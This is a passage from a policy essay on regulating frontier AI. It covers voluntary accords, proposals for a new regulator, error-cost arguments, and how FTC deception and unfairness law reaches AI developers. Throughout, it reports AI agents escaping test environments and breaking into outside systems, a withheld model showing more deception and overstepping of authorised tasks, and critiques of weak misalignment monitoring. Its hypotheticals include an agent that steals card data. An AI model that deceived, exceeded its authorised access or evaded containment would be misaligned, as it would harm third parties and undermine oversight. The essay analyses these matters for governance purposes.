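Secrecy has also affected the government's other voluntary scheme. Trump's June order called for a framework for evaluating advanced models, and in August the White House announced that it had finished it. It refused to reveal what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). People outside the government and the companies could not tell whether a developer was following it.

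### Pauses and a withheld model

The best evidence for self-restraint comes from OpenAI, which paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 after a research model had gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company describes changes that go beyond cutting off the internet. Its strongest models now continually test the containment for ways out. Staff must also prepare safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A model needs one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before public release.

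OpenAI also gave up a planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developer and users intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Sam Altman told CNBC the next day that OpenAI was "pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model", as Rugaber and colleagues reported.

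With these decisions, OpenAI stopped work on its most valuable projects for eleven days and held back a product it had been about to sell. No agency ordered it to do either. The FTC confirmed its investigation only on 30 September, after OpenAI had made both decisions, and it is hard to see how the agency could have discovered the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra before release without OpenAI's own test results. The case for developers looks strong here on speed and technical knowledge.

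It is less clear that OpenAI would have done the same without outside pressure. By 20 September it had faced months of bad publicity, and state attorneys general were asking about evidence. The threat of enforcement may have made voluntary restraint more attractive. The pause was decisive, but it came only after OpenAI's earlier fixes had proved inadequate. The company had again failed to keep a model off the internet, almost four months after one of its teams first saw agents getting out.

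The commercial sacrifice also didn't last very long. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. That may mean OpenAI fixed the problems efficiently, but OpenAI itself set the standard, ran the tests and judged the result, so the public has to trust it on all three.

### Late disclosure and METR's review

Developers' greater knowledge protects other people only if the developers share it promptly, and OpenAI did not do so after the Medicare and wiki incidents. Other signatories of the accord have had similar accidents. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems from test environments, and Meta has also disclosed a testing incident, according to Mascellino. Companies found many of these problems in their own records, sometimes months later. An earlier warning could have helped the victims, and perhaps other developers whose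 test environments had the same weakness.

An outside review of Anthropic raises the separate problem of whether a developer's own knowledge is good enough. In one of the risk reports it publishes on its models, Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their developer did not intend, was low as of July 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examined that claim in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026).

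METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If METR is right, safety depends mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and this protection will weaken as the models improve, even if Anthropic keeps all its present safeguards.

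METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of the report. These examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Supporters of self-regulation can fairly point out that Anthropic gave METR, a critical reviewer, access to confidential material. METR's review is a good example of what the accord's external auditors could do. But METR could only criticise Anthropic, not make it improve its monitoring or delay a model, and a company that disliked such a review could choose a more lenient auditor next time.

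### Earlier promises and how companies kept them

The accord follows similar promises to the Biden administration. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments at the White House on issues such as testing, security and public reporting of their systems' flaws. More companies joined later. The administration presented the commitments as an immediate step while it pushed Congress to pass laws. James Steyer, who runs the nonprofit Common Sense Media, warned at the time that many technology companies do not "walk the walk" on voluntary pledges, as Fortune (2023) reported.

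Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani later tested that prediction in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring rubric and applied it to what 16 companies had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was only a little over half. The companies scored lowest on protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. They averaged 17 percent on this commitment, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

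These scores measure public evidence of compliance, so they do not show that 11 companies left their models unprotected. A company might have excellent security and good reason not to describe it in detail. But outsiders often could not find out whether companies were keeping their promises. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies making such commitments disclose how they meet them, in a form that others can verify. The September accord does little about this, even though five of its six company signatories had also made the 2023 commitments.

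It is too early to score the accord, because its first deadlines have not passed. For the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, a panel of experts graded developers on their safety practices in general and gave none of them better than a C+. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, which is a reason for some caution about the grades, but they are consistent with the study by Wang and colleagues. The best companies are far ahead of the worst, and a voluntary system does little to make the worst improve.

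Meanwhile, companies continue to make new promises. In December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft were among those that agreed to ten principles for a "human-centred approach" to AI after a meeting with King Charles III at Dumfries House in Scotland, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

### What rivals do to self-restraint

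Even a developer that wants to be careful may lose money by doing so. Suppose a developer could delay a model for two months of extra testing, at a cost of $200 million in lost profit. The testing would reduce the chance of an accident that does $10 billion of damage by five percentage points. The delay would therefore prevent $500 million of damage on average, and society would want the developer to wait. But if the developer would have to pay for only a fifth of the damage, waiting would save it just $100 million, so releasing the model without the delay would be more profitable.

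Rivals make this worse. Much of that $200 million may be profit from customers who would go to a competitor during the delay. If all developers waited, most of those customers would still be there two months later, and the delay might cost each company only $50 million. Waiting would then be worth it, even for a company that pays for a fifth of the damage. Each developer might therefore be willing to wait if the others did, and yet none waits alone. (The figures are invented, but the problem does not depend on the exact amounts.)

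Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied a more formal version in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams compete to build a powerful AI first, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. They found that more teams and greater hostility between them can each increase the danger. More surprisingly, the danger also rises when teams know more about one another's progress, because a team that knows it is only slightly behind has a strong reason to cut corners.

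Some developers have allowed for this problem in their safety policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. In early 2026 Anthropic loosened a commitment to hold back development if its safeguards were not ready. It argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development and the world could be less safe.

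The developers' main reply to people who ask why they do not simply stop is that a cautious company at the frontier can discover better safeguards, show that customers will pay for them, and influence its rivals and the government, whereas a company that drops out can do none of this. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra also shows that developers sometimes hold back a model despite competition. But each company can regard itself as the cautious one and use this argument to excuse almost any release. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told Rugaber and colleagues that reducing the risks would take legal liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics" behind developers' unsafe decisions.

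Developers' second reply is that common rules would let them be careful without losing ground. In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Fatima Faisal Khan, 2026) explains that the blueprint proposed, among other things, a "reverse federalism" that would write recent and pending state laws into a national one. Amodei and other executives have also called for the industry to slow down together, which raises problems under competition law. Their case for common rules is persuasive, but in making it they concede that developers cannot solve the problem one company at a time. A voluntary accord can help companies that already want to cooperate, but it cannot bind a developer that never signs, or stop a signatory from leaving when a rival gets ahead.

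## The case for a new regulator and the case for restraint

Rules that bind every developer need someone with legal authority to enforce them. Lina Khan would start with existing agencies. Two other camps think this is a mistake, for opposite reasons. One considers the FTC's general prohibitions too weak for frontier AI and wants Congress to create a regulator with powers designed for it. The other fears that officials will use those prohibitions to block useful products on little evidence, and trusts courts and customers to correct most of the companies' errors.

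### Regulatory debt

*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) applies the programming idea of "technical debt" to government. Programmers take on technical debt when they use shortcuts to ship software on time. The product works, but every feature they later build on the shortcuts takes longer, until they have to stop and rebuild. Regulatory debt, in the paper's account, builds up when officials rely on laws written for other purposes and industries because Congress has not passed any that suit the new technology.

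In one of their examples, from June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict what foreigners can obtain, to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Both restrictions ended within weeks, after informal negotiations. So the federal government can already hold back a model quickly, but informal negotiations leave no published standard for the next developer to follow. The legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, whom Ramzanali and Lenhart cite, call this "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute or ordinary agency rules.

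The FTC's data security cases arguably also fit the description. Ten years after its first cases over weak security, the agency still had to persuade a court in the Wyndham case that it had authority over cybersecurity. Any new use of an old law can prompt the same challenge to an agency's authority.

Ramzanali and Lenhart also argue that Congress never dealt with concentration and surveillance in the markets around AI. Developers train models on data from social media and data brokers, run them on rented cloud computers, and reach customers through search engines, browsers and app stores. A law covering only a few frontier companies would therefore be incomplete, in their view. They want an expert agency that enforces rules on safety testing, transparency, competition and data protection.

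Executives have given more support to a cheaper idea, an AI version of FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed it in the summer of 2026, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised it. Ramzanali and Lenhart reply that FINRA works only because it enforces securities laws that Congress passed, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, doubts that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with those laws and that supervision. Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, reportedly told Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

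Ward Cunningham, the programmer who coined "technical debt" in 1992, thought it was reasonable to take on some debt to have a product that works today. By the same reasoning, the FTC should probably keep bringing cases while Congress deliberates. Ramzanali and Lenhart have a good argument against treating those cases as a permanent substitute for legislation, but a much weaker one against bringing them.

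### Powers to act before release

The most detailed request for new powers has come from a developer. On 30 November 2026 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation for frontier AI. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out its five parts:

1. **Risk assessments.** A company would assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or started using one internally. It would also have to disclose serious incidents.
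2. **Outside testing.** Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine each model for biological, cybersecurity, loss-of-control and other national security risks. The government could block a release, and could also block internal training or use, if the risk to the public were unacceptable.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
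4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** The law would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own abilities without human involvement. One method is a waiting period before a much stronger model may help to build its successors.
5. **Pacing.** Legislation would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), the waiting period would last 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted one of 14 days. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the company has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called a very substantial delay when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The difference between 14 days and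 60 roughly indicates how much more cautious Amodei thinks the industry could be if the law applied to everyone.

OpenAI's withheld model, GPT-6.1 Astra, shows what the second part would change. If OpenAI had released the model despite its poor alignment test results, the FTC would have had to learn of the problem, investigate, and then prove that the company had deceived consumers or was likely to injure them. Under Amodei's plan, government testers would have seen the model's behaviour themselves and could have stopped the release.

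The plan would also cover models that no customer ever uses. An internal OpenAI agent breached the Medicare portal, and the victim was a foreign government agency. Consumer protection law is even harder to apply to recursive self-improvement, the activity that worries Amodei most. A company that lets a model redesign itself in a closed data centre has sold nothing and may have made no promise about it. An agency with only general powers would struggle to find a violation before something went wrong.

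Approval before release also changes a company's incentives. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology firms, says that penalties from agencies such as the FTC have become "little more than a budget line" for those firms. A drug maker obeys the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) because it cannot market a drug without the agency's approval. Approval also shifts the burden of proof from the agency to the maker, which has to show that its product is safe.

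AI has no comparable gate, and Congress would have to decide where to put one. The AI Now Institute asks whether the AI market includes every company that develops an AI system for its own use, which would make Walmart an AI company. A size threshold would exclude Walmart, but it would become outdated in the way Dean Ball describes.

### Deadlines and default rules

In *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, Karen Kornbluh (2026), a former US ambassador to the OECD, makes a broader case for public control. She argues that AI companies have broken their promises to police themselves, while carmakers, banks and drug makers must follow safety rules. She cites a test in which investigators from the Government Accountability Office, the research arm of Congress, posed as attackers. Within 12 hours they got each of four leading chatbots to produce workable plans for a bombing and an attack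 on the power grid.

She admits that expert agencies have a poor record of their own. She thinks industry influence and slow procedure were already weakening them. Supreme Court rulings have since let the president dismiss the leaders of most independent agencies without giving a reason, and ended judges' practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. She would give the agency less discretion. Congress would write specific duties and firm deadlines into the statute, and if the agency missed a deadline, a default rule would take effect automatically.

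In 1984, Congress gave the Environmental Protection Agency a timetable for setting treatment standards for hazardous waste. If the agency missed the deadline for a type of waste, the law would ban companies from disposing of that waste on land. Companies that wanted to keep using landfills therefore had a reason to want the agency to set the standards on time.

In its comments on OpenAI's June blueprint for a federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that the blueprint requires a federal evaluation before release but does not let the evaluator block a model. If the evaluator misses its deadline, the developer may go ahead, so developers would gain nothing by helping the evaluator finish on time. The testing centre that would do this work has a budget of about $10 million a year, according to Kornbluh, against the $2.1 billion that the FDA spends on overseeing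 drugs. Because the centre has so few staff, letting developers release models when evaluations are late could turn the evaluation into a formality, but making them wait could hold back safe models for months.

Members of Congress have proposed several versions of advance control. Kornbluh describes most of the proposals below, and Hashim (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*.

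| Backers | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders | Ban recursive self-improvement |
| Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran | Make the largest developers keep a working off switch for their most powerful models |
| Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Require incident reports; have government-assigned testers check models before release or broad internal use; make developers liable for reasonably foreseeable injuries |
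| Mark Kelly | Give technical, security and health agencies six months to define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards that each level needs |
| Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan (FRONTIER Act) | Require outside evaluators, subject to standards and licensing, to assess companies for catastrophic risk; override state laws on frontier AI |
| Adam Hamilton (senator-elect) | Create an agency modelled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission |

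All of these require a statute. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expected the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought that some Republicans had seen the results of inaction and might cooperate. Even if a statute passes, an agency will need time to hire staff and write its first rules, so existing law will have to serve until then.

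### Who would control the regulator

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture". The phrase usually describes an agency that comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control, but Sacks meant that large developers can afford expensive rules and start-ups can't. VandeHei and Allen reported that he said the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses are now building.

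Size thresholds would address much of this. In June, Anthropic proposed that its framework cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ basic computing operations, by developers that either earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development, according to Quartz (2026). A start-up adapting a small model for a law firm would fall far below these thresholds. But such thresholds would also exempt small models that anyone can download, which VandeHei and Allen say worry safety advocates too because users can strip out their safeguards.

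Anthropic supplied better evidence for the capture objection. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, the company said that officials need the power to stop, or at least discourage, the deployment of any model with a significant chance of causing a catastrophe. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim found that the draft would let outside evaluators certify themselves. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no deference to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer and its users, but the draft did not tell it to consider the harm from releasing the model. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI and stop state courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk.

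Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft turned the company's existing proposals into legislative language for a few congressional offices and did not include everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, was unpersuaded, arguing that a company that offers lawmakers a template shows what it is prepared to accept. Cimino did promise to revise the language on state laws. By the end of November, Amodei was asking for blocking through a "well-defined administrative process" and for a federal law that left states free to go further in most areas. Public criticism therefore changed at least the company's stated position, though the public learned what the company had been asking for only because of a leak.

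The draft also has a more sympathetic explanation. Hashim thinks Anthropic was protecting itself from a capricious executive branch, since Commerce had forced it to suspend its models only four months earlier. A power to block training is dangerous if an administration uses it to punish critics or reward friends. Judicial review is a sensible protection against that, but a court that decides every technical question from scratch will be slow.

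An agency that starts out honest can also drift towards the industry it regulates. The AI Now Institute cites a 2022 estimate that fees from applicant companies fund 65 percent of the FDA's work. The agency negotiates the fees with the industry every five years and reports to the companies on its spending and whether it has met its deadlines. Kornbluh would give an AI regulator its own source of funds, like the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which draws its money from the Federal Reserve. She would also let citizens sue to enforce the rules and let state attorneys general enforce federal requirements, so that a developer could still face enforcement if the regulator went easy on it.

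That answers most of Zephyr Teachout's objection, which was to a regulator that replaced every other enforcer. But an agency that deals with half a dozen companies, and hires from them, is probably easier for an industry to win over than one like the FTC that oversees most of the economy. *Regulatory Approaches to AI Liability* (Sharma and Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that putting all of AI under one agency would have serious drawbacks. A regulator confined to the most powerful models would avoid some of these, because the FDA would still handle medical uses and financial agencies would still handle lending.

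### Error costs

Supporters of restraint begin by arguing that any of these agencies would make mistakes. An official can let a harmful product through or stop a good one. Stopping a good product also hurts people, who go without a better medicine or a cheaper service but rarely know what they have missed.

Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, *H* the harm if the agency lets a dangerous model through, and *B* the benefit the public loses if the agency blocks a safe one. Blocking does less damage on average when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *B*. If *H* and *B* are equal, the agency should block a model only when it is more likely than not to be dangerous.

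In a 1984 article on antitrust, Frank Easterbrook, a law professor who later became a federal judge, argued that a court's mistake lasts longer when it bans a useful practice than when it allows a harmful one. If a court wrongly allows a firm to overcharge, the high prices attract competitors, who bring them down. If it wrongly bans a useful practice, every firm has to stop using it, and nobody can then show that it was useful. Applied to AI, his argument implies that customers will abandon a bad model and injured people will sue, while a wrongful ban may stay in place for years.

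In *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have*, written in October 2026 for the free-market Foundation for Economic Education, John Chisholm explains why regulators might lean towards blocking. An agency faces hearings and headlines if a drug it approved kills someone, but if it delays a drug that would have saved people, nobody can identify the patients who died. He gives the example of drones, which operators must still keep within sight under federal rules unless they get a waiver. Amazon can pay for the application more easily than a start-up can.

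Amodei now advocates regulation, but he has conceded part of the case for restraint. In his June essay, he wrote that regulators often lack the information to make complicated economic trade-offs, and that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks of AI would take or how best to test for them. Laws written then might well have been useless. He evidently thinks enough has since become clear to justify regulation.

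The best reply to the error-cost argument uses the same formula. If *H* is 99 times as large as *B*, blocking is justified whenever the chance of danger is above 1 percent. Easterbrook's second step also fails in the worst cases, because no competitor or court can reverse a disaster that kills large numbers of people, and a bankrupt developer cannot compensate the survivors. The people who gain from AI are also better organised than Chisholm's patients. Developers have money, lawyers and access to the president, and they would publicise any model that was wrongly blocked.

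Supporters of restraint fairly reply that anyone can justify a ban by imagining a large enough *H*. Chisholm places AI on the rising side of a cycle of panic that earlier followed printing, cars and aeroplanes. That view is harder to defend for some risks after the incidents of 2026, in which agents escaped their test environments and broke into real systems. But an enforcement agency would still have to guess about the far larger disasters on which the case for blocking training mostly depends. The error-cost argument is therefore strong against a general licensing scheme for ordinary AI products and weaker against limits on the few most capable models.

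### Fair notice

A company should be able to find out what the law requires before the government punishes it. In its account of a panel of past and present FTC commissioners, ACT | The App Association complains that unclear standards may make companies hesitate to develop AI tools at all. It wants the FTC to concentrate on fraud and actual harm, and to hold people who misuse a tool responsible before its developer. ACT is a trade group for the app industry, and it acknowledged in 2022 that more than half of its funding came from Apple. Its members and Apple would benefit from narrower FTC enforcement. Some commissioners without that interest have taken a similar view, notably when they dissented in a case against Rytr, an AI writing tool.

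The complaint is stronger for frontier AI than it was for Wyndham's passwords and firewalls, because experts have not settled how much testing a model needs. The court in that case required only fair warning of what the statute means, which gives an engineer little guidance.

The FTC also has a political reason to be careful with broad standards, because Congress can weaken an agency that goes well beyond what legislators expected. In 1978 the FTC proposed limits on television advertising of sugary foods to children, and The Washington Post accused it of trying to become "a great national nanny". Congress then cut back the agency's powers. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) applies this history to AI.

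But a lack of notice is a reason to write clearer rules, which the supporters of a new regulator want. Under Kelly's plan, for instance, a developer could look up its model's hazard level and the safeguards required. A company that objects to both vague and specific standards is objecting to being regulated. That is a respectable position, but it has to rest on the error-cost argument, because better notice would not resolve the company's objection.

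### Competition between developers

In March 2026, Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the White House's National Economic Council, told an antitrust conference that concentration did not seem to be a problem in AI "right now", because the United States had at least five frontier developers and their models overtook one another on some benchmark every week. He concluded that enforcers should be wary of intervening, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026).

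Baasch was right about the rivalry, which has continued. It is good evidence against breaking up developers or capping their prices, but much weaker evidence about safety. Customers can punish a developer whose model gives bad answers, but Hugging Face was not a customer of the agents that broke into its servers. A business choosing between two models also has little reason to pay more for the one less likely to harm strangers. Intense competition may even make things worse, because each developer loses more customers by waiting. Ramzanali and Lenhart would add that models can compete even when the cloud services and app stores they depend on are concentrated.

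### The premise that Chisholm shares with Khan

"There is no AI exemption," Chisholm writes, in almost the same words that Khan used on X. Both start from the fact that fraud, negligence and antitrust law apply whatever technology a company uses. Chisholm mentions a 2024 case in which a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for a refund policy that its chatbot had invented. The airline had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. The passenger won only about 800 Canadian dollars, but the tribunal did not need an AI statute to decide the case.

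Khan concludes that agencies should bring more cases now and that Congress should add rules. Chisholm concludes that legislators should hold back until experience reveals a harm that existing law cannot deal with. He argues that thousands of judges deciding real disputes will learn more about AI than a central body writing rules in advance.

They differ partly over who has to act for the law to work. Chisholm says liability gives developers a strong reason to prevent harm, but that depends on someone suing them and winning. If private plaintiffs struggle to prove negligence in software, and agencies hold back as Baasch advises, developers have little to fear from existing law. Anyone who opposes new laws because existing law is enough should want existing law enforced, so on this point Chisholm's argument supports Khan's investigations better than it supports a passive FTC.

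The other disagreement is about which mistakes are small enough to learn from after they happen. Judges could work out the rules for airline chatbots case by case because each mistake was small. Chisholm accepts that some dangers call for a rule before anyone is hurt, but he asks lawmakers to name the danger, show why current law falls short, and fit the remedy to it. A waiting period before a model helps to build its successor could pass that test, since the danger is specific and consumer protection law does little to address it. The wide-ranging agency that Ramzanali and Lenhart propose would have much more difficulty passing, because several of its tasks, such as encouraging competition and protecting data, overlap with work that the FTC already does.

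## How far consumer protection law reaches frontier AI

John Chisholm, Lina Khan and the present FTC agree that AI companies are not exempt from existing law. The FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers over dangers that their technology may pose to consumers, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). But building something dangerous does not in itself break the FTC Act, so the agency would have to show that a particular developer deceived consumers or treated them unfairly.

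### The tests for deception and unfairness

The FTC (1983) set out its test for deception in a letter to Congress, and it still uses that test. A case needs three elements:

1. A statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead. The FTC does not have to find anyone who actually believed it.
2. It is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances. If a company aims a claim at one group, the FTC asks how an ordinary member of that group would understand it. It would expect more scepticism from an engineer buying a coding agent than from a teenager using a chatbot.
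3. It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what consumers buy or do.

The FTC presumes that a claim is material if it is express or significantly involves health or safety. If a company only implies a claim, the FTC may need evidence, such as a survey, that consumers inferred it.

Sayyed (2026) points out in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* that the company's motive is irrelevant. Companies also need a reasonable basis for a factual claim when they make it. A developer that advertises an untested safeguard may therefore break the law even if the safeguard turns out to work.

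Unfairness does not require a false statement, so it can reach a company that kept quiet. Congress wrote the test into section 5(n) of the FTC Act in 1994, and it also has three elements:

1. The practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
3. Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

Three hypothetical cases show where these tests work and where they don't. In the first, a developer advertises that its agent never goes beyond the limits a user sets, although the agent exceeded them in 4 percent of the company's own test runs. In the second, a small retailer buys an agent to compare suppliers' prices, and the agent breaks into a supplier's server and copies its customers' card details. In the third, which has not yet caused any harm, a developer uses an unreleased model for its own research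 with weak safeguards, although tests suggest the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

| Element | Contradicted safety claim | Agent that breaks in | Internal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deception:* misleading statement or omission | Met | Doubtful: depends on what the seller told buyers | Missing, unless the company has described its internal safeguards in public |
| Likely to mislead a reasonable consumer | Met | Doubtful | Missing |
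| Material | Met | Met, if there was a safety claim | Doubtful, even if there was a claim |
| *Unfairness:* substantial injury to consumers | Doubtful: depends on what the agent does outside its limits | Met for the cardholders, doubtful for the supplier | Doubtful |
| Not reasonably avoidable | Met: buyers relied on the claim | Met | Met |
| Not outweighed by benefits | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful |

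### A safety claim that internal tests contradict

The FTC would probably win the deception case. "Never" is a precise claim, the company's own results disprove it, and the law presumes that the claim matters to buyers. A disclaimer deep in the terms of service would not help the company much, because the FTC judges the overall impression and does not accept fine print as a correction to a false headline.

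In 2024 the FTC brought a similar case against Evolv Technologies, which sold AI weapons scanners to schools. It alleged that Evolv had exaggerated how well the scanners worked. According to the complaint, a student had carried a seven-inch knife past one of them and used it in a stabbing. The FTC did not need a theory of AI safety because its case compared what Evolv told schools with what the scanners did.

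Developers seldom make claims as clear as "never". The FTC generally ignores puffery, meaning exaggeration that ordinary consumers do not take seriously, and a slogan about building AI responsibly is probably puffery. But the FTC once rejected a puffery defence from a company that called its television antenna an "electronic miracle", because the company's other exaggerated claims encouraged buyers to take the phrase seriously. A developer that put "safe" beside a chart of test results would find it similarly hard to defend the word as puffery.

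Statements about overall risk are harder to challenge as deceptive. METR, for example, thought Anthropic's claim of low catastrophic risk was probably right but inadequately supported. Under the 1983 policy, a company may be liable for an opinion that it does not honestly hold or whose basis it misrepresents. An outside reviewer's criticism of the methods does not prove either. Deception law therefore works much better on claims that someone can check, such as how often a test failed, than on the most important judgement, whether the model is safe enough.

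### An agent that breaks into a stranger's systems

The supplier in this case never bought the agent, and neither did the people whose card details it copied. The FTC Act does not define "consumer", and section 5(n) does not require the injured person to be the company's customer. In 2010 a federal appeals court agreed with the FTC that Neovi was liable for an unfair practice. Neovi's website let people create and send checks without properly verifying that they controlled the bank account, and fraudsters used it to draw on the accounts of people who had never dealt with the company.

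The cardholders would therefore almost certainly count as consumers. Whether the supplier does depends more on its size. The FTC has long treated small businesses as consumers when someone cheats them, but a large technology company that has to rebuild its servers is very different from the people Congress meant to protect. An agency would do better to build its case around the individuals whose data the agent took.

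Causation should be possible to prove. After the Wyndham decision, a company can be liable for foreseeable damage even when outside hackers cause it, and here the developer's own product causes it. The developer might blame the retailer for giving the agent too much freedom, but that defence gets weaker with each published incident of an agent breaking into a system without being told to.

How the FTC weighs benefits depends on how it defines the practice. If the practice is selling the agent, the FTC has to count everything useful the agent does for all its users, and it may well lose. If the practice is selling the agent without a particular control, such as a block on using passwords that the user did not supply, the FTC has to count only the burdens of adding that control, including any loss of usefulness. The narrower definition is fairer to both sides, but it requires the agency to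 know which control would have worked.

The retailer may also have a complaint. The FTC treats a sale as an implied claim that the product is fit for its purpose, and an agent that illegally breaks into a computer system while comparing prices arguably isn't. It is hard to say whether a reasonable buyer would have expected some risk of this by late 2026.

Other laws cover some of the same conduct. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) identifies three that website owners can use against automated visitors: the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (the main federal law against hacking), contract law, through a site's terms of service, and the law of trespass to property. The paper argues that courts shaped these rules for simple programs that copy web pages, and that they fit AI agents badly. The anti-hacking law mostly punishes intentional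 access, so it is hard to apply when no person intended the access. Trespass usually requires damage. In *Intel v. Hamidi*, California's highest court rejected Intel's claim against a man who had sent tens of thousands of its employees unwanted emails, because he had not harmed its servers. A claim over an agent that quietly copies files might fail for the same reason. An unfairness claim requires neither intent nor damage to a machine, so the FTC may have an easier case than the victim.

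### A dangerous model used only inside the company

The fullest study of what existing law can do about frontier models is *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, from the Institute for Law & AI. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) reviewed the federal powers that might let the government track or license such models, from the Defense Production Act to the Atomic Energy Act, and concluded that existing law cannot support a full licensing system. They ranked the FTC's consumer protection powers among the more promising, but thought the agency unlikely to use them for licensing.

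Bullock and colleagues model their argument for the FTC on its data security cases. The agency would claim that releasing a model commercially without following best practices for safety is an unfair or deceptive practice. If courts accepted this, the FTC could reach settlements with one developer after another that required safeguards, outside audits and even the deletion of unlawfully built models. Bullock and colleagues regard this as a temporary substitute for licensing. They also doubt that courts would go as far as the FTC's staff, who advised companies in 2021 that a model causing "more harm than good" was unfair.

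The theory applies only once a model is commercially released, and this model has not been. A deception claim fails because the company has told consumers nothing about the model. Even if the company had published a policy on internal models, the FTC would have to show that the policy mattered to people choosing a different product, such as a chatbot subscription. Some business customers might care, but most people probably choose a chatbot for other reasons.

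An unfairness claim does not formally require a sale. Training a model that supports a company's products is very likely conduct "in or affecting commerce", as section 5 of the FTC Act requires. People outside the company also cannot avoid a danger they don't know about. So the case depends on injury, and on whether a disaster that has not happened is likely enough to count.

The Hugging Face and Medicare intrusions fall between this case and that of the agent that breaks in, because OpenAI was using the agents internally but the damage happened outside. The lack of a sale matters less here because an intrusion actually occurred. It is harder to identify an injured consumer, because the main victims were a company and a government agency. Section 5 might still apply even though Services Australia is foreign, because since 2006 it has covered some foreign harm if important parts of the conduct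 took place in the United States. But the Medicare portal's aggregated statistics are a weak basis for claiming substantial injury.

### Whether a possible catastrophe is "likely" injury

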